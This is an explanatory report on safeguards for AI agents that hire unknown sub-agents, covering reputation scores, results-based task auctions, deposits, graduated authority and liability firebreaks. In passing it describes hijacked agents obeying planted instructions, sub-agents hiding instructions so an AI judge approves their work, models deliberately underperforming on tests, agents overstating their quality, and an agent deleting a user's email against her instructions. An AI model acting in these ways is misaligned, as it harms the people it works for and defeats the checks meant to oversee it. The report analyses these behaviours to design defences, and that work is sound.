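# Can reputation, markets and bounded trust make it safer for AI agents to delegate to unknown sub-agents?

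## What it means for one AI agent to hire another

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages. Such agents write code, book travel and answer customers, and they increasingly delegate parts of their work to other agents. The delegator is the agent that hands over a task and bears the result, and the sub-agent is the one that takes the task on, whoever owns it. A company that runs both agents can at least look inside the sub-agent, which makes delegation easier than when the sub-agent belongs to a stranger.

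AI agents already hire agents run by strangers. The main standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. An agent publishes a "card" that gives its address and describes its skills, and other agents read the card and send it tasks without human involvement. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant in its operating system with agents inside individual apps. A separate standard, x402, lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe among the 40 members of the body that maintains it. In June 2026 the crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace where agents post work, find another agent to do it and pay on delivery, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils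 marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026).

### One job, two hirings

Suppose a small coffee importer asks its assistant agent whether to accept a supplier's offer of a fixed price for next year. The assistant can read the firm's accounts and email but has no special knowledge of coffee. It finds a research agent run by another company and offers it $40 for a briefing. The research agent lacks harvest and shipping figures, so it buys them from a data agent for $5. At each step, a task, money, data and permissions pass between the agents.

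| | Assistant to research agent | Research agent to data agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether the fixed price is a good one | Supply five years of harvest and shipping figures |
| Money | $40, on delivery | $5, in advance |
| Data | The supplier's offer and the firm's yearly volumes | A list of countries and dates |
| Permissions | Read access to one folder of past invoices | None |

The research agent rightly passes on fewer permissions than it received. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), Google DeepMind's proposal for a market in delegated tasks, would require each agent in a chain to pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs, so that an attacker who compromises the last agent does not gain access to everything the first agent can reach. In practice, much depends on how careful the parties are. Under an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent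 (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the delegator obtains passwords and access tokens outside the protocol, and a sub-agent that needs more access partway through pauses the task and asks for it. A careless assistant could respond with credentials for the whole mailbox.

Liability follows the contracts, and the assistant has a contract only with the research agent. If the data agent's shipping figures turn out to be invented, the assistant can claim against the research agent, which must then pursue the data agent itself. The assistant may never learn that a data agent was involved because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, a contractor may not want its client to know who its supplier is.

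Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that, under the current standard, a delegator receives only the sub-agent's card, a task number, messages, the finished product and the task's states, such as "working" and "completed". The sub-agent itself marks the task "completed", and by design the delegator can't see its tools, memory, model or plan.

### Incompetent, self-interested, hostile

The importer's briefing could be worthless for quite different reasons.

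An incompetent sub-agent tries to do the job and fails. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages en masse, and nobody profited from the deletions.

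A self-interested sub-agent could do the job well but earns more by doing it badly. The research agent might run a cheap model, read two sources instead of twenty and still collect its $40. The software doesn't need to have literal interests for this argument to hold. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal agents that steer their own clients, doesn't assume that an agent has intentions. It treats the agent as a function from inputs to recommendations and tests only whether the expected price of its recommendations is higher when the client's data suggest that the client is wealthy. An agent can fail that test even when the client has told it to ignore willingness to pay.

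The interest usually belongs to the company that runs the agent and chooses its model, instructions and price. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they note experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. They expect the situation to change as agents come to act for many owners with unknown aims.

A hostile sub-agent has a goal other than earning the fee. It may steal the data that came with the task, return figures with subtle errors, or deliver good work with a hidden weakness that someone can exploit later. The hidden weakness is especially hard to catch because the rest of the work is fine. A hijacked sub-agent does the same damage on behalf of an outsider, though its owner may be honest. It reads an email or a web page containing planted instructions ("send your mailbox credentials to this address"), mistakes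 them for its client's instructions and follows them.

These distinctions matter because fines, lost custom and bad reviews all work through profit. Write *g* for what a sub-agent gains by cheating, *p* for the chance that someone catches it, and *L* for what it then loses in future business or forfeited money. A sub-agent that cares only about profit will do honest work when

*g* < *p* × *L*.

If the research agent saves $12 by using the cheap model, and one in ten such cheats is detected, *L* must exceed $120, three times the fee, to make cheating unprofitable.

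The threat of lost profit doesn't improve an incompetent agent's work, because the agent isn't choosing between good work and bad. Its owner may tire of the losses and withdraw it, which helps the next client. If an agent has been hijacked, the attacker gains *g* while the agent's owner loses *L*. If it is hostile, *g* may be the importer's bank login, which is worth far more than any penalty that anyone would accept on a $40 job. So lost profit deters only self-interested sub-agents. Against the others, a delegator has to screen, check the work or put less at stake. Unfortunately, it often can't tell which kind it is dealing with, because a wrong harvest figure looks the same whether it came from a mistake, a shortcut or sabotage.

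### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Economists study hiring as a principal-agent problem, in which a "principal" relies on someone who knows more than it does and may want something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to language-model agents, including agents that covertly pursue their own goals. The theory is mainly about two kinds of ignorance on the principal's part.

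Adverse selection arises when a buyer can't judge quality before hiring. In the economist George Akerlof's standard example, used-car buyers can't tell a sound car from a "lemon", so they will pay only for average quality, which drives away the owners of sound cars. The same can happen to the importer. Suppose half the research agents on offer write briefings worth $60 to it, half write briefings worth $10, and all their cards read alike. A briefing from an agent picked at random is worth $35 on average, so the $40 fee is too high. A good agent with costs of $38 can't work for $35, so it leaves, and the agents that write $10 briefings remain. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of simulated labour markets for agents, predicts that the problem will especially affect newly introduced agents, which have little public record.

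Moral hazard arises when an employer can't see what a worker does after being hired. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see whether a worker digs hard. The worker will find either $2,000 or $500, and digging hard raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing from the extra effort and shirks, so the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the worker digs hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

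Sub-agents can easily shirk unseen. What a sub-agent reads during a task stays in its own working memory, not the delegator's. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can readily interpret, and it typically composes explanations for its decisions afterwards. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds that a sub-agent, unlike a human worker, can choose which model does the work. Billing by computation is a poor remedy because the client can't see how much of it went into real effort. The paper instead analyses contracts that pay in proportion to the result, and derives the threshold at which the sub-agent's most profitable choice of model changes.

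Payment by result works only if the payer can judge the result. A mine owner can see the gold, but a customer at a garage can see only that the car runs again, not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. These include markets for credence services, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving them. The seller can then do too much, do too little, or charge for work it never did, and an agent that bills by computation could do any of these.

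The coffee briefing is a credence service. Next year the importer will know whether prices rose, but that won't reliably show whether the briefing was careful, because luck also affects the outcome. Code that comes with a set of tests is much easier to judge. The data agent's figures are harder to judge than the code but easier than the briefing, since the assistant could compare them with official statistics if it were willing to spend the time.

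### Reliability along a chain

Even honest sub-agents sometimes fail, and the more of them a task depends on, the more likely it is to fail. If the research agent and the data agent each succeed 95% of the time, and both must succeed, the importer gets a sound briefing about 90% of the time. A chain of five such agents succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a chain of ten about 60%. For a five-agent chain to succeed 95% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

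The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one link's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If all five links always failed on the same jobs, the chain would succeed 95% of the time. If their failures never coincided, it would succeed 75% of the time. Shared failures therefore make the chain more reliable, if anything, but they make checks less reliable. Suppose the assistant hires a second research agent to review the first, and each errs on one job in twenty. If their errors are independent, both go wrong on one job in 400. If both run on the same model and share its blind spots, that could be as many as one in twenty, in which case the review would catch none of the first agent's errors.

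Buying from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Pairs from one company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. This measures which wrong answer two models give, not how often they go wrong together, but it is what matters to a delegator that treats agreement as confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it shared their mistakes.

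*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports something similar for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture. But some of the correlation comes from how it is measured. The forecasts are all compared with the same outcomes, so any three cautious forecasters will miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

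### What "safer" could mean

Someone who says that a mechanism makes delegation safer may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

An *incentive guarantee* is a proof that, under stated assumptions, a sub-agent profits most by working honestly. In the terms above, it shows that *g* is less than *p* × *L* for every kind of cheating the assumptions allow. It covers self-interested sub-agents, but not incompetent or hijacked ones.

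A *loss bound* is a limit on what the delegator can lose, whatever the sub-agent does. It applies only to the kinds of loss it counts. If the assistant sends no secrets, grants no permissions and prepays $40, its direct loss can't exceed $40. But if the importer then signs a ruinous contract because of a bad briefing, the bound doesn't cover that loss.

A *measured reduction* is a fall in fraud, failure or loss observed in an experiment or in real use, without a proof that guarantees it. It can include kinds of failure that no theorem covers. But it depends on which agents were present, and cheats may adapt once they learn how a mechanism works.

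The mechanisms fall into five families. A reputation score sums up reports on an agent's past conduct so that delegators can decide whether to hire it. Cheats attack these scores with Sybil identities (many identities secretly run by one party) or an identity reset (dropping a bad record and returning under a new name). In a task auction, would-be sub-agents state their costs or chances of success, and those statements determine who gets the work and what it pays. A deposit is money that a sub-agent puts up in advance and forfeits if someone shows that it cheated. A trust network is a graph in which each link records how much one party is willing to risk on another. A delegator then deals with strangers only through parties it already trusts, and only up to those amounts. Cooperative dispositions are agents' tendencies, from training or instructions, to deal honestly even when cheating would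 benefit them.

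## Google DeepMind's proposal for a market in delegated tasks

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the fullest case for letting agents hire unknown sub-agents through a market. They argue that a delegator needs less trust in a sub-agent whose results it can check, and they design the market around that check. The paper reports no experiments and proves no theorems, so it neither measures a reduction in risk nor guarantees that the market's incentives would work.

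### Splitting a task until someone can check it

The central rule is "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator may hand over a task only if it can precisely verify the outcome. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until every piece can be verified with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

Under this rule, the coffee importer's assistant wouldn't buy its $40 briefing whole. It might split the job like this:

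| Piece | Price | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of harvest and shipping figures | $5 | Compare a sample with official statistics |
| A program that works out what the fixed price would have cost in past years | $8 | Run it on cases with known answers |
| A list of clauses that let the supplier change the price or volume | $4 | Find each clause in the supplier's offer |
| A judgement on whether to accept | $23 | None |

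The assistant would draw up several such plans and find out what agents on the market would charge for each, how long they would take and how likely they were to succeed. It would keep the rejected plans in case the chosen one failed. It might give some pieces to people. It would skip this procedure for small, safe jobs, because negotiating, contracting and checking can cost more than the job is worth.

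The checks vary in strength. Looking up each clause would expose an invented clause but wouldn't reveal that one was missing. Every piece can also pass its check while the plan leaves out something important, such as finding out whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy. In this example, the assistant has to judge the plan without any knowledge of coffee.

### Bids and contracts

The assistant then advertises each piece. Tomašev and colleagues favour many separate market hubs over a central register of agents, which they think wouldn't scale. Agents reply with bids, as in the Contract Net protocol of 1980, and can also converse to settle unclear terms before committing. A sample bid in the paper offers to finish in 300 seconds for $5 in digital dollars, handle the data on a secure processor and post a 50-cent bond. The assistant checks the bidder's skill certificates and weighs price against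 speed, privacy and the chance of failure.

The winning bid becomes a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment and releases it once the work meets set conditions. The contract specifies how the work will be checked and the penalty for failing the check. It also protects the sub-agent by requiring a client that cancels halfway to pay compensation and by letting either side renegotiate after an unforeseen event. If a sub-agent defaults and the job goes back to auction, that sub-agent may have to cover any increase in price. A data agent that abandoned the $5 job would owe $2 if its replacement charged $7.

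Both sides also agree in advance how closely the assistant may watch. The least demanding option is to check only the finished work. The most demanding is for the sub-agent to report its intermediate results and reasoning as it goes. These reports can mislead, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it. If the data are confidential, the sub-agent can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that it ran an agreed computation correctly. Such a proof would confirm that the importer's program had run as written, but not that the shipping figures fed into it were true.

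When a task fails midway, the response depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. A failed search can pass automatically to another agent, but if the failed step is critical and irreversible, the job must stop or go to a human. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest waiting periods before a task goes out for bids again, to keep two barely competent agents from passing it back and forth.

### Payment and disputes

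The assistant could verify finished work by running the tests itself, paying an outside auditor, demanding a cryptographic proof, or putting the question to several agents and rewarding those that gave the majority answer. Majority voting is risky because models often share blind spots, as Kim and colleagues found. If most of the agents make the same mistake, they earn the reward and any agent that was right gets nothing.

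Once satisfied, the assistant signs a statement that the sub-agent completed this task to this specification on this date. The contract pays out, and the statement joins the sub-agent's record. If the assistant raises no objection within a fixed period, the contract treats the work as accepted. To object, the assistant must post a bond that matches the sub-agent's deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. An error discovered after the period ends still lowers the sub-agent's reputation, even if the sub-agent no longer owes any money.

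### The piece that nobody can check

Splitting the task further won't make "should we accept?" verifiable, because it only produces more facts about coffee that someone still has to weigh. Tomašev and colleagues give more than one answer for such tasks. On a strict reading of their rule, the assistant can't delegate the judgement at all. But they also write that tasks with low verifiability need either a highly trusted sub-agent or expensive oversight, that matters of taste typically need a human to specify what counts as good, and that disputes over subjective work should go to the panel. All of these again depend on the trust that verification was meant to replace.

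The dispute procedure suits this kind of work especially badly. The judgement is a credence service, so the importer can't tell within, say, a week whether the agent was careless. If a briefing were careless but persuasive, the importer would have no grounds to object, so the payment would be released and the case would never reach the panel.

The importer can buy the checkable pieces from strangers and either do the judgement work itself or pay someone it already trusts to do it. Both options are sensible, but either way the market makes only $17 of the $40 job safer.

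### Reputation and graduated authority

The proposal relies on reputation where work can't be checked or checking it would take too many resources. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from trust, which is one delegator's private view of whether the agent will do as it should. For example, an agent with an excellent record in translation may still not meet a law firm's requirements for a contract.

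The proposal describes three ways to record an agent's past performance. A permanent ledger lists each job with its outcome, cost and punctuality. Nobody can rewrite it, but an agent can inflate its score by accepting only easy jobs. A "web of trust" collects signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents, from other agents or recognised bodies. These are more specific, but each is only as reliable as its issuer. A behavioural record scores how the agent worked, including how clearly it explained its reasoning and whether it followed safety rules. This could reveal a dangerous shortcut that happened to produce a good result. However, an agent could also raise its score by writing a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

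The record then determines how much freedom the agent gets, which the paper calls "graduated authority". Little-trusted agents face mandatory oversight and a limit on the value of each transaction, while those with strong reputations work with minimal intervention. If newcomers could take jobs worth up to $10, an unknown agent could bid for any of the importer's three checkable pieces but not for the $23 judgement.

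A value limit caps only how much of the payment can be lost, and the cap rises as the agent's record improves. A dishonest agent can do fifty small jobs honestly to earn a higher limit, then cheat on a large one. The risk of ruining its reputation deters it only if its future earnings are worth more than that one job.

### Permissions and blame along a chain

An agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work based on its certificates or reputation score. In areas such as health care or critical infrastructure, Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to get access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends, with a human's approval where appropriate. Permissions should limit operations as well as data, so that an agent may, for instance, read certain rows of a database but not change them.

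They suggest narrowing permissions at each step of a chain by using access tokens that carry their own restrictions. The importer's assistant could issue a token that gives read-only access to one folder of invoices. The research agent could restrict the token further, perhaps to a single year, before passing it on. Some agents might also need separate permission to choose who else gets access, since an agent that can read invoices competently may be a poor judge of other agents. An agent without that permission would consult an outside verifier before hiring.

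If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, an automatic "circuit breaker" should cancel its active tokens all along the chain. This would quickly contain a hijacked agent, but rivals could also abuse it. The paper lists false failure reports as a threat, and a burst of them could cut off an honest agent mid-job.

The research agent is responsible for the data agent's work, so it must check the data agent's figures. It then gives the importer's assistant its own work and the signed records of that check. The assistant verifies the research agent's work and confirms that it checked the data agent properly. If the importer still suffers a loss, it can recover only as much as the research agent's owner can pay.

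No user can realistically audit the last agent in a chain of six or seven. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. If these requests come too often, people start approving them without looking. The paper also warns against putting a human in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

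### Threats the proposal concedes

The most serious threat to a market that relies on verification is an attack on the verifier. A hostile sub-agent can hide instructions in its finished work that tell an AI judge to approve it. If the attack succeeds, the contract pays the sub-agent, which also gains a signed credential that makes its record look better to its next client. Software tests aren't vulnerable to these hidden instructions, which is another reason to prefer them where they exist.

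Clients can be hostile too. Tomašev and colleagues describe clients that send harmless-looking jobs to probe an agent for weaknesses, and others that send long series of questions to copy its model or instructions. A client can also split an illegal task into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a different agent. Contract-first decomposition makes this easier because it makes small tasks with no visible purpose normal in the market.

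Other threats affect the whole market. One party can create many fake identities (a Sybil attack) to distort reputations or auctions, and agents can collude on prices. A malicious prompt can spread by making each agent that reads it pass it on. If most agents depend on a few underlying models, one flaw can make many of them fail together. The paper recommends several layers of defence, including secure hardware, minimal permissions, filters on incoming text and signed identities, but does not estimate how often an attack would get through.

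Competition can also make delegation less safe, even without an attacker. Checks take time and money, so agents that skip them can undercut agents that don't, and poorer users may end up with the unchecked service. Tomašev and colleagues want compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. A market won't produce these checks by itself, so some authority would have to impose them.

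### Keeping the agents' market apart

Five months before the delegation proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) considered in *Virtual Agent Economies* what happens when such a market fails as a whole. They point to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading apparently set off a sudden market collapse before people could react. Agents that negotiate and buy at similar speed could harm the firms they work for just as suddenly.

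Their remedy is a "sandbox economy", a set of markets for agents with controlled links to the human economy. They call the strength of those links permeability. One way to reduce it is to give agents their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. If prices in the agents' market collapsed, the importer might lose the balance it had converted, but not the money in its bank account. A completely sealed market would be useless, since the importer eventually has to buy coffee, but trouble can spread through any useful link.

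Inside the sandbox, AI monitors would watch transactions and flag possible fraud. Automated adjudicators could freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and people would decide only the hardest or most serious cases. The same paper suggests giving every user an equal starting sum of the agents' currency, so that the rich don't outbid everyone else. It says this may not be enough, and cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

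Separation limits how far a failure spreads, but it doesn't help the importer tell a good research agent from a bad one. It is also hard to arrange because no single company controls it. Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default, and Visa and Mastercard's involvement in x402 supports that expectation.

### Six grounds for trusting an agent

Both DeepMind papers give reputation a large role. Hu and Rong (2025) are more cautious about it in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*. They compare six reasons one agent might rely on another, using the agent standards of 2025 as examples, including ERC-8004, a blockchain registry of agents and their reputations.

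| Ground | What the delegator relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, or the credential out of date |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent ran | Costly, and limited to what one can specify |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | Useless if nobody detects the cheating |
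| Reputation | Reports from past clients | Slow to build and open to fake reports |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Makes the agent less useful, and may have gaps |

Hu and Rong would rely on proof and stake for high-impact actions, and they regard constraint as non-negotiable for any language-model agent. Reputation may help a delegator rank eligible agents or decide how often to check them, but it should never replace a core safeguard. One reason, specific to language models, is that an agent with a spotless record can read a planted instruction and act on it before its record reflects any problem.

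They turn this into four tiers. Public queries need little more than a self-description, read-only access and limits on use. Small, reversible payments need signed requests, receipts, a small refundable deposit and a minimum reputation. Actions with serious consequences require proofs or agreement among several validators, tightly limited permissions, and a deposit or insurance matched to the worst likely loss. Life-critical work requires all of that plus human oversight and backup agents. The importer's assistant might look up coffee statistics in the lowest tier and buy the $5 data in the next. Signing a year's supply contract would probably belong in the third.

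Hu and Rong differ from Tomašev and colleagues mostly on routine work, where graduated authority would let a well-regarded agent operate with few checks. Both groups want strict permissions and strong evidence for high-stakes work. Hu and Rong are more convincing on reputation, because it fails in cases such as a hijacking or a long-planned fraud, where a good record does the most harm.

Google DeepMind's preferred safeguards also have limits. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful instruction, and that a deposit doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to lose it. No cryptographic method can show that a commercial judgement was wise, so proof can't settle the importer's question. The remaining option is to constrain the assistant, so that it at least can't sign the contract without the importer's approval.

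### What has been tested

Many components of the DeepMind proposal already work individually. Zero-knowledge proofs, restricted access tokens and contracts that hold payments all exist, and programmers use automated tests every day. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, PayPal and others, lets a user sign an authorisation that caps what an agent may spend.

Contract-first decomposition, graduated authority, circuit breakers and liability firebreaks are argued for but not tested in the paper that proposes them. The same is true of the separate currencies in *Virtual Agent Economies* and the four tiers in Hu and Rong's comparison. Existing standards would also need changes before anyone could run the combined scheme. Tomašev and colleagues note that A2A has no standard place to attach a proof that the work is sound, and that AP2 can't hold back payment until the work passes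 a check. *Virtual Agent Economies* says theory alone is insufficient and recommends supervised trials on limited problems, such as running a university campus's energy grid.

The DeepMind proposal includes no measured reduction in risk. Evidence of that kind may come from *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. It pays for open-source tools that let agents coordinate securely, for basic theory, and for an "Arena" in which teams will compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes the Arena as a live, adversarial environment that should measure both what secure multi-agent systems can do and how they fail. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) says that by the end of the programme the agency wants benchmark and competition results showing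 that the tools are trustworthy, cheap and robust to attack.

ARIA planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the first teams, which are building tools such as sealed computing environments for agents and watermarks in robots' movements. One theory team is working on models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer, which would let a delegator verify more kinds of tasks.

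Early evidence for the contracting step of the DeepMind design comes from one of the short projects that ARIA funded before the main programme. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro reports that pairs of language-model agents that didn't trust each other negotiated useful contracts and made them enforceable by writing them as smart contracts. Marro gives no success rates and doesn't describe any attempt to cheat. Even a perfectly enforced contract can act only on conditions that someone can check, so it could withhold $8 for a program that failed its tests but couldn't be used to detect a careless $23 judgement.

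## Task auctions that pay contractors by result

The bidding step in Google DeepMind's proposal follows a procedure from *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980), which described how computers in a network could assign tasks to one another without a central scheduler. Those computers had no reason to mislead each other because they were solving one problem together, but strangers in a market do. A delegator that takes the lowest or most confident bid rewards bidders that cut corners or exaggerate. Later researchers fixed this problem by making payment depend on the result, so that a winner that fails has to pay the delegator. They proved that, for a single task and under stated conditions, every bidder then does best by bidding honestly.

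### How the Contract Net hands out work

Smith's main example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its computers have sensors but little processing power, and others have the reverse. A computer that needs sensor readings becomes the "manager" of that task (the delegator), and one that supplies them becomes a "contractor" (the sub-agent). A computer can be both at once on different tasks.

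The manager announces the task in a message that briefly describes the job, states who may bid (only computers in area A that have a sensor), lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. Each eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received. In the traffic example, it ranks the nearest manager's highest and waits until just before that manager's deadline to bid, in case a closer manager announces a task. Its bid gives its position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The manager picks bidders that together cover its area with a suitable variety of sensors, and sends each an award that names the sensors to use.

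The contractor may send interim reports, and it sends a final report with the result. It can also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager in turn. If the original manager cancels the contract, the subcontracts end too. If a contractor breaks down, its manager announces the task again.

Smith's bids describe equipment but include no price, and failure carries no penalty. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing among language-model agents, calls this treatment of failure simplistic. It adds that these agents' skills are hard to compare because they are qualitative and the results vary between attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version for language-model agents in which a bid includes the expected completion time, the resources needed and the bidder's confidence, but nothing in the procedure ensures that bidders report their confidence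 honestly.

### Cheap bids and confident bids

When bidders have different owners, they want payment, and hiring the cheapest can cost more overall. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2014) compares a data centre that costs £10 and always succeeds with one that costs £5 and succeeds one time in ten. Hiring the cheaper one repeatedly until the job was done would cost £50 on average. Choosing on price also tends to select for unreliability, since an agent that does without testing, spare capacity or a better model can bid less. In the paper's running example, a firm called PoorRender wins a film company's work on price although it knows it lacks the staff to finish.

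One fix is to admit only bidders that meet a quality threshold and then let them compete on price. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes this for a platform that passes users' queries to language models. With high probability, all but a vanishing fraction of queries go to the cheapest provider that meets the threshold. But the platform has to know which providers meet it, and a delegator doesn't know this about a stranger.

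Asking bidders how likely they are to succeed doesn't help by itself. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) consider a delegator that hires whoever claims the best chance of success and pays a fixed sum if the work succeeds. If trying costs nothing, every bidder claims to be certain of success, since a higher claim can only win it more work.

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated delegation to ten agents, three of which overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. This put them above every honest agent. A delegator that went by claimed quality hired one of the three every time and got work of average quality 0.55, while one that chose at random got 0.68. A delegator that went by true quality, which the simulation supplied, got 0.95. Choosing by claims did worse than choosing at random in 10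 of 36 variants of the simulation, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a lot. It also did worse in a small trial with Claude models on ten reasoning tasks, scoring 8.90 out of 10 against 9.30 for random choice. Choosing the model with the best verified quality also scored 9.30, so verification in that trial avoided the harm from the false claim but did no better than random choice.

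### Making the winner pay for failure

A second-price auction is a standard way to get bidders to state their costs honestly. The lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid as payment, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Porter and colleagues extended this design to bidders that may fail to complete the task.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to the delegator if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and two agents bid.

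| | Cost | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 90% | $90 − $20 = $70 |
| B | $10 | 50% | $50 − $10 = $40 |

A should get the job, though B is cheaper. A direct extension of the second-price rule would pay the winner its *claimed* expected value minus the surplus available without it. B, which fails half the time, could then claim a 95% chance of success and win with a claimed surplus of $85. It would receive $95 − $70 = $25 whether or not it succeeded, and make a profit of $15.

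Porter and colleagues replace the claim with the outcome. The winner receives

*V* × *result* − *S*,

where *V* is the task's value, *result* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *S* is the best expected surplus that the other bidders offer. A negative amount is a fine.

| | A wins with an honest bid | B wins by claiming 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus without the winner (*S*) | $40 | $70 |
| On success | Receives $60 | Receives $30 |
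| On failure | Pays $40 | Pays $70 |
| Average payment | $50 | −$20 |
| Cost of the work | $20 | $10 |
| Expected profit | $30 | −$30 |

B now loses by lying. In general, a winner with true chance *p* and cost *c* expects a profit of *pV* − *c* − *S*, which is its true surplus minus the surplus of its best rival. Its bid affects only whether it wins, not this profit, and winning is profitable only if its true surplus is larger than its rival's. Bidders don't gain by understating their chances either. If A claimed only 50%, its apparent surplus would be $30, B would get the job, and A would miss out on its $30 profit.

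The delegator comes out $40 ahead whether or not A succeeds, because the winner in effect insures it. If A succeeds, the delegator gets work worth $100 and pays $60. If A fails, it gets no work but collects $40. If B wins by lying, the delegator comes out $70 ahead either way. Porter and colleagues prove that the delegator never loses money, whatever the bidders claim and whatever happens. Within the model, the auction therefore gives both an incentive guarantee and a loss bound, and the bound holds even if a bidder is honestly mistaken about its own ability.

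The rule also deters shirking. If A took the job and did nothing, it would save its $20 but be certain to pay the $40 fine. Success is worth $100 more than failure to A, as it is to the delegator, so A would gain by spending another $5 to raise its chance of success from 90% to 97%.

### The theorem and its fine print

For a single task, Porter and colleagues prove that honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy whatever the others bid, and that the task goes to the bidder with the highest expected surplus. They also prove that neither an honest bidder nor the delegator expects to lose money by taking part. All four results also hold for several tasks if the value of the tasks together to the delegator is the sum of their separate values.

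The proof assumes that each bidder knows its own cost and chance of success. The second-price auction for model providers in *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) likewise requires them to estimate their own quality accurately. The proof also assumes that bidders are neutral towards risk, meaning that they care only about their average earnings. After costs, A gains $40 nine times in ten and loses $60 the tenth time, a gamble that a small firm might refuse. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings show in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that in a broader setting the mechanism works if and only if the agents are neutral towards risk.

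Several further conditions matter more for safety.

The delegator shouldn't be the only one who observes whether the work succeeded. If A succeeds and the delegator reports a failure, the delegator keeps the $100 of work and collects the $40 fine, ending up with $140 instead of $40. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a delegator won't do this because it wants good contractors to stay in business. That might restrain a regular client, but it probably wouldn't do much to restrain a delegator that is hiring a stranger once.

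A neutral judge can make mistakes. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the auction to language models whose answers an imperfect evaluator marks as acceptable or not. Bidders still do best by being honest, but about their chance of satisfying the evaluator rather than their chance of doing good work. Suppose B's work is good half the time but persuasive enough to pass 95% of the time. B wins without lying. The delegator pays it $25 on average for work worth $50, and so gains $25 where it would have gained $40 with A. Without a rival bidder, the delegator would pay $95 on average for the same work. Chen and colleagues prove that the buyer is safe only under extra conditions, such as a runner-up good enough to absorb the evaluator's errors or an evaluator that errs on the strict side. In their simulations and benchmark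 tests, the auction gave a better trade-off between cost and performance than routers that predict each model's quality centrally. The coffee importer's $23 judgement still has no result on which payment could depend.

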